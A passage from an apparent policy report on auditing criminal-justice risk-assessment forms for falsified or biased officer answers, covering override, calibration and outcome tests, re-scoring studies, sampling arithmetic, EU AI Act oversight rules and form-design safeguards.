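Wⱼ and Mⱼ are the shares of white and minority drivers whom officer j ticketed at 9 mph over, and W₀ and M₀ are the same shares for the officers who gave no discounts. An officer who charged 40% of white drivers and 30% of minority drivers with that speed would have a bias of about 10 percentage points. The full model also adjusted for the place and time of the stop and for facts about the driver.

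The data covered 1,142,628 tickets from 1,591 officers. Lenient officers were at least 6 percentage points more likely to give a white driver the discount than a minority driver, compared with an overall rate of 45%. In the published version, Goncalves and Mello (2021) estimated that 42% of officers discriminated.

Chance explains little of the difference in estimated bias between officers. The estimates had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points across officers, while the average standard error of an officer's estimate was 1.4 points. The measure also worked with only an officer's first 100 tickets. Officers who ranked in the most biased 2% on those tickets ranked, on average, at about the top 8% on all their tickets.

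Still, removing the most biased officers would have done little to close the gap. The least lenient officers tended to work in counties with many minority drivers, so those drivers were less likely to get a discount even when an officer treated everyone alike. In the researchers' simulation, assigning more lenient officers to those counties almost eliminated the gap. Kentucky's bail decisions followed a similar geographic pattern.

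The study's data leave out drivers who got only a warning, so they would not show whether officers gave warnings unequally. After adjusting for place and time, the researchers found that lenient and strict officers wrote similar numbers of tickets and stopped similar drivers, which makes this less of a concern. They also had to drop nearly half of the original tickets, often because the driver's race was missing or they couldn't match the officer.

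An agency with a risk tool could copy the method by using officers with no excess of scores below the cut-off as its comparison group. But these officers would be a less reliable benchmark than Florida's strict officers, because an officer who never changes an answer near a cut-off may still ask different people different questions.

### Override rates by group

To test whether officials override results differently for different groups, an auditor needs the tool's result, the final decision, the person's group and the name of the official. Among people with the same score, the auditor calculates the share of results that officials override in each direction, then compares the groups. Ideally, the auditor compares people who came before the same official, because figures pooled across officials can show a gap even when every official treats both groups alike.

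A difference between groups means officials treated people with the same recorded score differently. They may have had a good reason, such as medical information that isn't on the form, so the written reasons matter too. But finding no difference is weak evidence of fairness, because officials may have treated the groups differently when they filled in the form.

The table adds overrides to the earlier example of two groups of 100 defendants. Every defendant has a true score of 5 and works odd jobs that don't meet the rule.

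| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Officer records a job, so the score is 4 and the person goes home | 30 | 10 |
| Recorded score is still 5 | 70 | 90 |
| Officer overrides the 5 and the person goes home | 7 | 9 |
| Override rate among recorded 5s | 10% | 10% |
| Total who go home | 37 | 19 |

The override rates are equal, but people in the first group are almost twice as likely to go home. An auditor who instead counted overrides per person would find 7% in the first group and 9% in the second, and might conclude that officials favoured the second group.

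An audit goes wrong if it treats the recorded score as a neutral fact when the score is part of the unequal treatment. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refused loans in neighbourhoods where minorities lived. An analyst who compares only borrowers from the same neighbourhood will not find this discrimination, because the lenders discriminated by neighbourhood.

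### Calibration by group

Calibration tests can detect altered answers that override rates miss. The auditor needs each person's recorded score, group and later outcome. The auditor then compares how often the predicted outcome occurred in each group at the same score or risk level.

Suppose 300 people from one group belong in a high-risk band, and 30% of them reoffend. Officers then inflate the scores of another 100 people from the same group, whose true reoffending rate is 10%, and push them into the band. The band now has 400 people from that group, of whom 90 + 10 = 100 reoffend, so the group's rate in the band falls to 25%. If officers leave the other group's scores alone, its members in the same band still reoffend at a rate of 30%, so the group with inflated scores reoffends less often than its scores predicted.

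An auditor could easily miss this gap or mistake it for chance. If the other group also has 300 people in the band, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 percentage points, so a 5-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. Both groups would need to be nearly twice as large for the same gap to reach 2 standard errors.

A clear gap can appear even if officers changed no answers, because the tool's weights might overstate the risk for that group. An auditor can check whether the gap appears in every officer's cases or only in some. If the gap differs a lot between officers with similar caseloads, the weights probably don't explain all of it.

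Federal probation overrides show how misleading a risk level can become. Cohen and colleagues found that 16.9% of people whom officers had moved into the highest level were arrested again within two years, compared with 27.9% of people with overrides whose original scores were moderate, one level lower. If officers had changed the answers instead of overriding the result, a low arrest rate in the highest level might have been the only sign that they had done so.

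The test can fail when detention hides outcomes. If judges detain most of the 400 people in the inflated band, nobody learns how many of those detained would have reoffended. Suppose the judges release only the 100 who seem safest, and 12% reoffend. If the same happens in the other group, the score looks equally well calibrated for both. Researchers can sometimes estimate the missing outcomes from lenient judges' cases, but a small court may have too few of those cases.

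Supervision can also change the outcomes. If it reduces reoffending equally in both groups, the comparison may still work. But officers may watch the group with inflated scores more closely and catch 20 people whose offences would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Recorded reoffending in that group then rises from 100 to 120 out of 400, or 30%, and the gap disappears.

A biased score can look accurate when the officials who fill in the form also record the outcomes. A probation officer who distrusts someone may give them an extra point for attitude and later report a breach that a colleague would have ignored, which seems to confirm the score. Arrests by a different agency are a better check, although they may reflect the same prejudice if police also watch that person's group more closely.

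### Outcome tests

An outcome test compares people who received the same decision, regardless of score, whereas a calibration test compares people with the same score. In a bail court, the auditor needs each defendant's group, the judge's decision and what happened after release. If released Black defendants miss court less often than released white defendants, judges may be releasing Black defendants only when they seem exceptionally safe.

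That conclusion can be wrong even if all the data are accurate. Suppose a judge releases everyone with less than a 20% risk of missing court, whatever their group. Half of the people released in the first group have a 5% risk and half have a 15% risk, so 10% of them miss court. In the second group, one-fifth have a 5% risk and four-fifths have a 15% risk, so 13% miss court. Under the outcome test, the judge would appear to have been stricter with the first group, despite applying the same standard to both.

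Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. A judge's standard is the risk of the riskiest person the judge would still release, and the average risk of everyone released is a poor guide to it. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) found that infra-marginality could produce misleading results in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. The paper proposed a "threshold test", which estimates each group's range of risk and the officials' standard together. But Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, point out that the test's results are sensitive to the model the researcher chooses.

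They suggest combining the outcome test with a simple comparison of decision rates. In a bail court, an auditor would have evidence of discrimination against a group if judges released its members less often and the members they released had better outcomes. In the example above, the first group is safer, so the judge would probably release more of its members. The two tests would then give conflicting results, so the auditor would not report discrimination.

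Gaebler and Goel prove that when both tests give the same result, the conclusion is correct under certain conditions. The main condition is that as risk rises, the share of people who belong to one group must either keep rising or keep falling. This condition can fail if officials find it much easier to predict risk in one group than in the other. It held approximately in data on loans, law students, COMPAS scores and police stops.

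The test flags possible discrimination when officers search a group more often but find illegal items less often, which suggests that they search its members on weaker grounds. When researchers applied it to 2.8 million stops by 56 police agencies in California, they found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

Outcome tests can detect the combined effect of biased answers and biased overrides, but they can't show which step caused it. They also rely on decisions broadly following risk. In the table of 200 defendants, officials released 37 people from one group and 19 from the other. If everyone in both groups was equally risky, those released would fail at the same rate, and the test would show no bias.

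### What each test can detect

The table applies if the agency has enough cases and compares similar ones. "Shared bias" means that all of the agency's officers treat one group more harshly when they fill in the form.

| Test | Answers changed to cross a cut-off | Shared bias in answers | Selective overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Yes, if some officers do it more than others or it starts at a known date | Only if it shifts scores across a cut-off and there is an outside comparison | No |
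| Edit histories | Yes, if officers change answers after entering them | Only in later changes, not in first answers | No |
| Scorer effects | Sometimes, but can't separate them from vague rules or poor interviewing | No, because officers don't differ | No, unless applied to overrides as well as answers |
| Override rates by group | No | No | Yes, among people with the same recorded score |
| Calibration by group | Yes, if the changes affect one group more and outcomes are reliable | Yes, but can't separate it from bias in the tool's weights | No, if it uses the original scores |
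| Outcome tests | Sometimes, if the changes affect who gets released | Sometimes, but can't show which step caused it | Sometimes, if decisions broadly follow risk |

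## Audits that compare the form with fresh evidence

Suppose a defendant tells a pretrial officer that he used heroin last month. The officer records no drug history and writes "denies drug use" in the notes. The score matches the answers, the answers match the notes, and the edit log is empty because the officer changed nothing after entering it. If the officer does this for only a few people, clustering and calibration tests are unlikely to detect it. To show that the form is wrong, an auditor needs evidence that didn't come from the officer, such as a recording, a second interview or another agency's records.

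Collecting this evidence costs much more than querying stored data, so auditors usually check a sample. A larger sample doesn't help if all the evidence comes from the officer who filled in the form.

### Re-scoring from the file

The second scorer should not see the original answers or score, and both scorers need the same rules and sources. In its *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022), APPR asks each jurisdiction to specify where the data for each item come from. Under its *PSA Requirements* (2022), agencies must check scoring accuracy continuously and show all nine answers in every report, so a re-scorer can see afterward which answer differs.

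Kennealy (2018), in *Are Pretrial Services Officers Reliable in Rating Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools?*, tested a seven-item tool in one American county. From the 3,445 forms completed in two months, he randomly chose five from each of 21 officers. Two supervisors re-scored the 103 forms that had complete files, using the officers' interview notes and official records.

Officers and supervisors agreed on each of the seven items on 92% to 99% of forms, but they reached the same total on only 74.5% and the same risk level on 83.3%, because occasional disagreements on single items add up. Similarly, if 98% of individual answers on San Francisco's nine-item forms are right, as the sheriff's check seemed to suggest, about one form in six still contains an error.

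Raw agreement can also look impressive when nearly every answer is "no", because two people would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of forms on which the scorers agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each says "yes". In Kennealy's study, officers recorded recent drug use for 35% of defendants and supervisors for 43%. By chance, both would say "yes" on 0.35 × 0.43 = 15% of forms and "no" on 0.65 × 0.57 = 37%, so pₑ is about 0.52. They actually agreed on 92.2%, which gives a kappa of 0.84. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For risk levels, Kennealy used a weighted version that treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement. It came to 0.72, which he rates as "good".

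Kappa doesn't show whether the officers were too lenient or too harsh, so an auditor should count the disagreements in each direction. Kennealy's averages imply that officers recorded recent drug use in 36 cases and supervisors in 44. They disagreed on this item in eight cases, so in all eight the supervisor must have recorded drug use where the officer had not. If both directions were equally likely, all eight disagreements would go the same way less than 1% of the time, although this item was one of the most lopsided of the seven. When the risk levels differed, the officer's was also lower in most cases.

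Kennealy doesn't discuss this pattern. The officers may have given people the benefit of the doubt, or the supervisors may have read the files too strictly. But the supervisors must have found some sign of drug use in the files, so the officers had not hidden it completely. An officer who wanted to hide it would also leave it out of the notes.

Kennealy recognises that re-scoring from an officer's notes can repeat that officer's mistakes. He is somewhat reassured that agreement was about as high for the interview items as for criminal history. This is weak reassurance, because a supervisor who relies on incomplete notes will tend to agree with the person who wrote them. Kennealy also doesn't say whether the supervisors could see the original answers, which would have made agreement more likely.

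Re-scoring is fairly cheap. If each file takes half an hour, 103 files take about 50 hours.

### A second interview

A second officer can avoid relying on the notes by interviewing the person again. In *Reevaluating inter-rater reliability in offender risk assessment*, Van der Knaap, Leenarts and colleagues (2012) randomly paired 38 Dutch probation officers and told them not to discuss their clients. Both officers in each pair interviewed and scored the same people, and 75 people completed both interviews.

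The researchers mostly measured agreement with a statistic called T, which works much like kappa. T was 0.68 for the total risk score, 0.78 for emotional wellbeing and 0.43 for attitudes. Only one of the eight items on thinking and behaviour reached even moderate agreement.

The study was expensive. Each assessment took four to five hours, so the second round alone used more than 300 hours of officers' time, and each participant received €25. The interviews were 31 days apart on average, so someone could have lost a job between them. An auditor should therefore ask about the person's situation on the date of the first form.

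Van der Knaap and colleagues conclude that the information reaching judges is "largely free from rater bias". That conclusion is too strong, because two officers who share a prejudice will agree with each other. The officers also invited their own clients to take part, so an officer who had altered a client's form could leave that client out. In an audit, someone else should choose the clients at random after the first officer has submitted the form.

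A cheaper option is for a second officer to sit in on the original interview and score it separately. This removes the delay, but Kennealy warns that officers may behave differently when someone is watching. The observer also hears answers only to the questions the first officer asks.

### Recordings and call-backs

A reviewer can check an interview from a recording. For example, the reviewer would complete the DASH domestic-abuse form from body-worn video before seeing the officer's answers, and mark whether the officer asked, steered or skipped each question. Kappa can measure agreement on the questions the officer asked. For the rest, the useful figure is how often the officer ticked "no" without asking. This would catch false "no" answers like those researchers saw English officers record.

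Auditors can review only the interviews that were recorded, and reviewing a recording takes at least as long as the interview. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reports in *Staffordshire Police has made improvements, but further changes are needed* that officers there did not always wear body-worn video and that 38% of domestic-abuse victims declined the DASH. If officers record mainly the interviews they expect to go well, the videos will make their work look better than it is. An auditor should therefore count each officer's missing recordings rather than replace those cases with others.

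Reviewers can make mistakes too. In *An Examination of the Inter-Rater Reliability and Rater Accuracy*, four trained students used the LS/CMI, the probation tool, to score nine audio-recorded interviews, and researchers compared their scores with experts' scores. The students agreed with one another reasonably well, but their accuracy varied widely between items.

In a call-back, the auditor phones the person and asks a few factual questions, such as whether jail staff offered an interview or whether the officer asked if the abuser had ever strangled them. The auditor then calculates how often the replies contradict the form, or uses kappa for yes/no answers. A call takes minutes, though many will go unanswered. Call-backs could reveal things that re-scoring from the file would not, such as a Virginia jail recording a refusal that never happened, or an officer completing a DASH without speaking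 to the victim again.

Memories fade, however, and a defendant may have a reason to claim a job he didn't have. People without a stable phone number or address are also harder to reach, and officers may fill out these people's forms less carefully. In domestic-abuse cases, a call could alert the abuser, so the caller needs a safe time and number.

### Payroll and court databases

An auditor can also match the people on the forms to payroll or court records for the relevant date. Getting legal access may take months, but checking every form then takes little work. Kappa is less useful here because databases tend to be wrong in one direction. A payroll record for someone the officer recorded as unemployed is good evidence of an error, but a missing payroll record for someone recorded as employed is much weaker evidence, because the person may work for cash. The auditor should report these two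 kinds of mismatch separately.

If people in one group work for cash more often, the check could falsely suggest that officers were inventing jobs for them. Court databases have similar gaps. The Spokesman-Review's *Auditors* reported that data limits in a Washington state audit probably affected the risk scores of some people in Spokane County with convictions in neighbouring Idaho.

### Identical cases with different names

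All the methods so far can miss a prejudice that both scorers share. A test with identical cases can detect it, because any difference between the groups must come from the scorers or from chance.

In Nebraska's probation records, minority clients averaged 19.0 on the LS/CMI, compared with 17.5 for others. Jimenez, Delgado and colleagues (2018), in *Validation and Application of the LS/CMI in Nebraska Probation*, tested whether officers' bias could explain the gap. They made two versions of a nine-page transcript of a real interview with an unemployed 24-year-old who had committed a drug offence. He was a Black man called Tyrone Ferguson in one version and a white man called Tanner Fitzgerald in the other. The researchers randomly gave the two versions to 213 officers, some before a day of refresher training and some after. The client's race made no significant difference to the total score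 or to any of the eight sections.

The study is good evidence against a large bias in how officers score a written interview, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. The published analysis implies that officers' scores for the same transcript had a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. With roughly 100 officers reading each version, the margin of error on the difference was about 1.8 points. If the true bias were 1.6 points, enough to explain the whole gap in the real records, the study would probably not have found a statistically significant difference.

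The 6.5-point spread is itself a large scorer effect. Differences in caseloads or interviewing can't explain it, because everyone read the same nine pages.

Test cases are easy to add to training, but officers may take more care when they know someone is checking. The Nebraska officers also had to recall the client's name on the test form, which may have led some to guess the test's purpose. And because they read a transcript instead of conducting the interview, the test couldn't detect whether prejudice affected which questions they would ask. An agency could hide test cases among ordinary work if its scorers never meet the defendant, as in Kentucky, but it would have to make sure no invented defendant reached a court.

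Raters also tend to agree more in research than in daily work. HM Prison and Probation Service's *Inter-rater reliability of the Extremism Risk Guidelines 22+ (ERG 22+)* (2019) found that expert raters agreed closely on several factors that practitioners scored inconsistently. In *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator proceedings*, Miller, Kimonis and colleagues found that, for all three tools they examined, agreement in real cases was lower than the test manuals reported. An agency therefore can't assume that the agreement figure in a tool's manual applies to its own staff.

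### What official inspections measure

Recent official inspections have mostly judged the quality of probation risk assessments rather than re-scoring them. Inspectors for HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Evaluating the impact of the Probation Service’s efforts to combat domestic abuse* read the records of 112 people in England and Wales who began supervision in February 2025. They judged that 62% of assessments sufficiently analysed the risks to adult victims and 54% sufficiently analysed the risks to children.

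Inspectors could identify a weak assessment by comparing it with other agencies' information. In one case, police had a report that a man had assaulted his partner, and his children had described drug use, weapons and abuse at home. His assessment said the children were at risk only if they saw him being violent or got "caught in the crossfire". But the inspectors didn't interview the officers who wrote the assessments, so they couldn't find out why an assessment left something out.

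Britain's National Audit Office reported that probation officers adequately assessed the risk of harm in 28% of cases in 2024, down from 60% in 2018–19 (Dunton, 2025, *NAO flags concerns over Probation Service reform programme*). These figures don't measure how often officers enter false answers, because an inadequate assessment may contain only true answers and a falsified one may still look adequate.

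The police inspectorate's audits of crime records come closer to testing for missing facts, because inspectors start from what people reported and check whether police recorded a crime. The audits can't find crimes that nobody reported. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?* estimates that forces recorded 94.8% of reported crimes in 2023–25 and 89.9% of reported domestic abuse crimes in 2021–25. In incidents that police closed as antisocial behaviour against a person, they recorded only 51.9% of the crimes involved, and half of the unrecorded crimes were harassment.

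### How many files to check

Suppose officers have altered 5% of an agency's forms and re-scoring always detects it. The chance that a random sample of 60 files contains at least one altered form is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If 5% of files were altered, a sample of 22, the number San Francisco's sheriff checked, would contain no altered files about a third of the time. A sample of 60 is enough to show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. If three of the 60 files are altered, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. The table shows how much larger the sample must be to give a more precise estimate.

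| Aim, if about 5% of forms are altered | Files needed |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one | 60 |
| The same, if re-scoring detects only half of alterations | 120 |
| Estimate the rate to within 2 percentage points | 460 |
| Estimate the rate to within 1 percentage point | 1,800 |
| 80% chance of detecting a difference between 7% in one group and 3% in another | 920, half from each group |

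Checking individual officers is harder still. If an officer alters one form in five, a sample of five files like Kennealy's will contain no altered forms about a third of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to the national crime audits. Office for Statistics Regulation (2024) reports recording accuracy of 80.5% in 2014 (±2 percentage points) and 92.4% in 2021–22 (±0.3). Simple random samples would need about 1,500 and 30,000 cases to achieve those margins. But a larger sample can't correct for a change in definitions. The inspectorate compares the 2023–25 results with earlier ones, even though the Office for Statistics Regulation warns that they are not comparable because the counting rules changed in 2023.

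Auditors can save work by checking more forms near a cut-off, where a changed answer is most likely to matter. Suppose an agency has 10,000 forms, and officers have altered 20% of the 1,000 scored near the cut-off and 1% of the other 9,000. A random sample of 300 would include about 30 forms near the cut-off, six of them altered. If the auditor checks 200 forms near the cut-off and 100 others, they should find about 40 altered forms near it and one elsewhere.

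The auditor can't then report that 41 out of 300 forms, or 14%, are altered. Each file from near the cut-off represents five forms, and each of the others represents 90, so the estimated rate is:

(40 × 5 + 1 × 90) / 10,000 = 2.9%

If the auditor happened to find two altered forms among the 100 others instead of one, the estimate would rise to 3.8%, so the auditor still needs a reasonable number of files far from the cut-off. Those files can also reveal fraud like that found in Colombia, where one town gave thousands of people the same low score.

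All this assumes that the auditor can recognise an alteration. In Kennealy's study, officers and supervisors disagreed on the risk level for about one form in six. At that rate, 60 files would produce about ten honest disagreements alongside the three altered forms, and the auditor would have to tell them apart.

### Assigning cases at random

Myhill and colleagues couldn't fully determine whether officers' answers differed because of the officers or because of their cases. An agency can test this by having its software assign each case at random to one of the officers on the same shift.

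Suppose two officers are each assigned 400 cases at random, and one records a drug history for 30% of them while the other does so for 20%. Random assignment should give both officers similar shares of drug users, and the gap is about 3.3 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The auditor must count each case under the officer originally assigned to it, even if officers later swap cases. Otherwise, an officer could make the caseloads unequal by passing difficult cases to a colleague.

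Like other comparisons between officers, this one doesn't show who is right or reveal a bias they all share. To find out who is right, the auditor would still need to re-score a sample of each officer's cases, preferably from recordings.

Chance already affects which of the qualified officers on duty handles each case. Random assignment therefore doesn't introduce the risk of getting a stricter officer, which agencies may worry is unfair. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) used a similar argument in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a study of college admissions. For 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which of two equally accurate models supplied the score that staff saw, so no applicant received a score from a model known to be worse.

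### What a disagreement shows about intent

One disagreement between the form and the evidence rarely shows whether an officer made an honest error or manipulated the form. Even if a defendant is recorded saying that he works ten hours a week and the form lists him as employed, the officer may have misremembered the 20-hour rule for employment.

To rule out the possibility that an officer didn't know the rule, the auditor can look at how the officer treats the same fact in other cases. Suppose recordings show that 20 of the officer's clients worked about ten hours a week. For ten of them, counting the work as a job would move the score below a cut-off, and the officer counted it nine times. For the other ten, it would make no difference, and the officer counted it once. An officer who didn't know the rule should have counted the work about equally often in both groups. This uneven pattern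 is strong evidence that the officer was choosing answers for their effect on the result.

To find out whether the officer also favoured one group, the auditor would have to compare people from different groups who worked the same hours and were equally close to the cut-off. This would take far more than 20 recordings.

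## Oversight rules and process designs that do not take inputs on trust

Audits usually find altered answers after a court has acted on them. Many agencies also have a person review each result before it takes effect, but the errors that reviewer can correct depend on the information they can see.

### What a reviewer can learn from the form

Suppose a judge sees a score of 4 on the invented five-item tool, along with the five answers that produced it. She can check the addition, and she can decide that an old missed court date should count for less than it does in the score, or that the charge is too minor for jail. She may also notice a contradiction, such as a full-time job listed for someone who has spent the whole year in prison. But she can't tell from the form whether a defendant listed as employed actually has a job.

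If she sees nothing else, her decision can depend only on the recorded answers and the score:

d = r(x̃, S)

Here d is her decision and r is whatever reasoning she applies. The software calculates S from x̃, so the score adds no information beyond the recorded answers. Two defendants with the same recorded answers look identical to her, even if their true circumstances differ. Better training can improve r but can't supply the missing facts.

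Even knowing how many answers are false doesn't help a judge much if she can't tell which ones they are. Suppose 100 defendants have a recorded score of 4, and she knows that 30 of them should have a 5, but not which 30. Releasing everyone lets those 30 benefit from false answers, while detaining everyone sends the other 70 to jail because of what officers wrote in other people's files.

A reviewer with other evidence can do better, as child welfare staff in Allegheny County did when a fault produced wrong scores. The San Francisco gun case showed that somebody also has to compare the form with the record, not just have access to it.

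### Which tools the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which it classifies by purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify tools as high-risk if police, probation services, prisons or criminal courts use them to estimate whether someone will reoffend. They also include tools that estimate whether someone will become a victim, and give domestic violence assessments as a "classic example". A developer can't avoid the classification by adding a human reviewer. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

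A tool must also count as AI under the Act. The Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Short checklists are a borderline case because the software only adds up points, but statisticians often derived those points from data.

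The agencies that use VioGén or the Dutch OXREC could therefore argue that the Act doesn't apply to them. The draft guidelines' examples suggest that the Commission would want to cover tools with these purposes, but a list of purposes doesn't settle whether a points table is AI. The Act doesn't apply to the American and Canadian tools, because the courts and probation services that use them are outside the EU. The English DASH is also used outside the EU, and it has no calculated result.

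None of the Act's duties for these high-risk tools applied yet in December 2026. They were due to start that August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Tools already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If VioGén counts as AI, a version with its planned new risk factors could have until 2030 to comply if introduced in November 2027, while a major redesign a month later would have to comply from the start.

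### What the Act requires

The official text of *Article 14* on the European Commission's page requires developers to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

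Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns oversight of the system and its output. If an officer ticks "no" for strangulation after the victim has said yes, the software works as intended and the reviewer sees no malfunction. A warning about automation bias might make the reviewer more sceptical of the result, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. The article requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance, and countries can waive that requirement for the police.

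Article 26 covers the agencies that use the tools, which the Act calls deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an agency that controls the input data must ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the tool's purpose. This requirement doesn't mention accuracy. Whether a defendant has a job is relevant even if the officer records it falsely. One could argue that systematically false answers make the data unrepresentative, but the wording fits a badly chosen dataset much better than a form filled in dishonestly. The EU's data-protection directive for police and criminal justice is more helpful because it already requires accurate personal data and, as far as possible, a distinction between facts and officers' assessments.

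Article 26 also requires agencies to give the people who oversee a tool enough training, authority and support. A conscientious agency could take "support" to include access to the interview recording and enough time to check it, although the Act doesn't say so.

The logging rules have a similar gap. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must automatically record events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but only remote biometric identification systems must record specific input data and the names of the people who verified a result. A risk tool's developer could log each calculation without keeping the answers an officer tried before the final one.

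Agencies must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. The OXREC predicts reoffending over two years, so an agency that deleted its logs after six months would lose the original answers long before anyone could compare them with what happened.

Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the division of responsibility between developers and deployers as asymmetric. This matters even more for false answers than for automation bias, because the developer has to build in the means of oversight, but the agency's own staff enter the facts, and the agency may prefer not to find out how accurate those entries are.

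The 2026 regulation could help auditors because it now lets agencies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias in a high-risk tool. According to the preamble, the bias may come from the agency's own actions. Agencies don't have to run these checks, and those that do must show that other data wouldn't work, delete the sensitive data afterwards and keep them from other parties. The last condition protects the people in the files, but it may also prevent an outside auditor from checking an agency that doesn't want to investigate itself.

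### Green's criticism of human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found two basic problems. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides often make decisions worse. Second, the promise of human oversight makes people feel safer about adopting a faulty tool and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

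He proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

The evidence on overrides by bail judges and federal probation officers mostly supports Green's first point. His second point is harder to test, but the Virginia agency that printed a disclaimer on its reports offers a possible example. Its officers disowned the recommendation and judges could say they had followed it, so it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a bad result.

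Approval in advance can't correct a mistake in an individual case. A public hearing might reveal that a formula gives too much weight to unemployment, but not that an officer misheard a particular defendant, so someone has to be able to correct that kind of error. The Allegheny staff show that people can sometimes do so, at least when they have evidence the software lacks and time to look at it.

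Green doesn't propose removing people from individual decisions, so the two kinds of oversight are compatible. His demand for evidence is also the right response to a vague promise of human review. An agency could test reviewers by giving them 100 forms with 20 planted errors, along with only the materials they would have at work, and counting the errors they find. If they find three, the agency shouldn't tell the public that human review will catch mistakes.

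However, a test before adoption can't show how staff will behave once they know the tool. Colombian municipalities started producing suspicious poverty scores after officials learned the formula. An agency that won approval with a pilot would therefore need to repeat the test on real forms a year or two later.

### Collecting the facts

False answers are easiest to prevent when officials don't have to enter the information themselves. Software can retrieve convictions, missed court dates and pending cases directly from court records, so an officer can't leave out a conviction by accident or on purpose. It could have found the San Francisco defendant's earlier incarceration if the other county's records were connected.

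Automatic retrieval puts any mistake in the database straight into the score. Where court outcomes are missing, it would make every defendant's dismissed cases look pending. It would also copy an inflated booking charge without checking it. Defendants therefore need to see the retrieved facts and have a quick way to correct them. An agency should keep both the original entry and the correction, because a correction can also be used to manipulate the score.

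Facts from interviews need precise definitions so that officers don't apply their own rules, as two Virginia colleagues did when one required 20 hours of work and the other 30. The evidence that precise definitions help is mostly indirect. Scorers in Kennealy's pretrial study agreed more closely than Dutch probation officers did about attitudes to crime, but the tools and methods also differed.

A precise definition can still be wrong for the weights, as OXREC's definition of employment was. A strict rule also treats someone who works 19 hours like someone who hasn't worked for years.

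A better design would have officers record the number of hours worked and the source of that number, and have software decide whether the work counts. An officer who wanted a defendant to qualify would then have to enter a specific false number instead of interpreting "employed" generously. An auditor could check the number with the employer. If many defendants were recorded as working exactly 20 hours, that would be as suspicious as Florida's many speeding tickets for exactly 9 mph over the limit.

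Forms should also have separate answers for "no", "not asked" and "declined". An officer who skipped a question can then say so, and a reviewer can see that the answer is still unknown. Tired officers may choose "not asked" for every awkward question. Managers can count those answers, but if they punish every one, officers will go back to ticking "no".

The software also has to score a missing answer somehow. Counting it as "no" rewards officers for skipping questions, while counting it as "yes" punishes defendants for staying silent. A fairer option is to calculate the lowest and highest scores the person could have:

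S_min = points from the known answers

S_max = S_min + points for every unanswered item

Suppose a defendant on the invented tool has a pending charge, worth 2 points, and nobody asked about drugs, also worth 2. The score must be between 2 and 4, so the recommendation is release either way. If the defendant has missed court once and has no job, the range is 3 to 5 and crosses the cut-off. The software should then prompt the officer to get the answer. If the defendant declined to answer, the judge should see both possible recommendations. This takes more time in borderline cases, and some defendants may wait longer in jail for a second interview.

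### Keeping the result away from the answers

An officer who doesn't know how answers affect the score can't choose them to get a particular score. Agencies can therefore have different people conduct the interview, handle the scoring and make the decision, as Kentucky partly does.

Kentucky's experience shows that the arrangement is practical, but it is weak evidence that the answers are more accurate, because nobody seems to have re-scored comparable cases from before and after the change. The remote specialist who does the scoring can't ask the defendant a follow-up question. If the interviewer writes "odd jobs", the specialist may have to guess whether that means five hours a week or 40. The interviewer can still influence the score by choosing what to write down.

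A simpler measure is to hide the running total while the officer fills in the form. This would have made it harder for the Virginia officer to "play with" answers near a cut-off. Colombia's poverty scores provide the best evidence that knowing how answers affect the score matters.

An agency can publish the points for each item while leaving the total off the officer's screen. Publishing the points limits the protection, because an officer can add up five items in her head, and after a few weeks she probably will without trying. Hiding the total also makes some honest mistakes harder to notice, because a surprising score can prompt an officer to check her entries and find that she ticked the wrong box.

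The officer should be able to correct the form after seeing the score, but the software should lock the first version and log every change. The log should record the old answer, the new answer, the time, the user, the reason and the evidence. Someone could still change an answer to get a different result, but the judge, the defence and later auditors would be able to see the change.

Detailed logs are also a form of staff surveillance. An officer who worries that every correction will look like cheating may leave a mistake uncorrected. Staff may also try to evade monitoring. Riley cites earlier research in which police officers interfered with patrol-car antennas so that managers couldn't hear their conversations. An agency could reduce the pressure on staff by using the logs to find patterns across many cases and by not treating ordinary corrections as misconduct.

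### Recording disagreement

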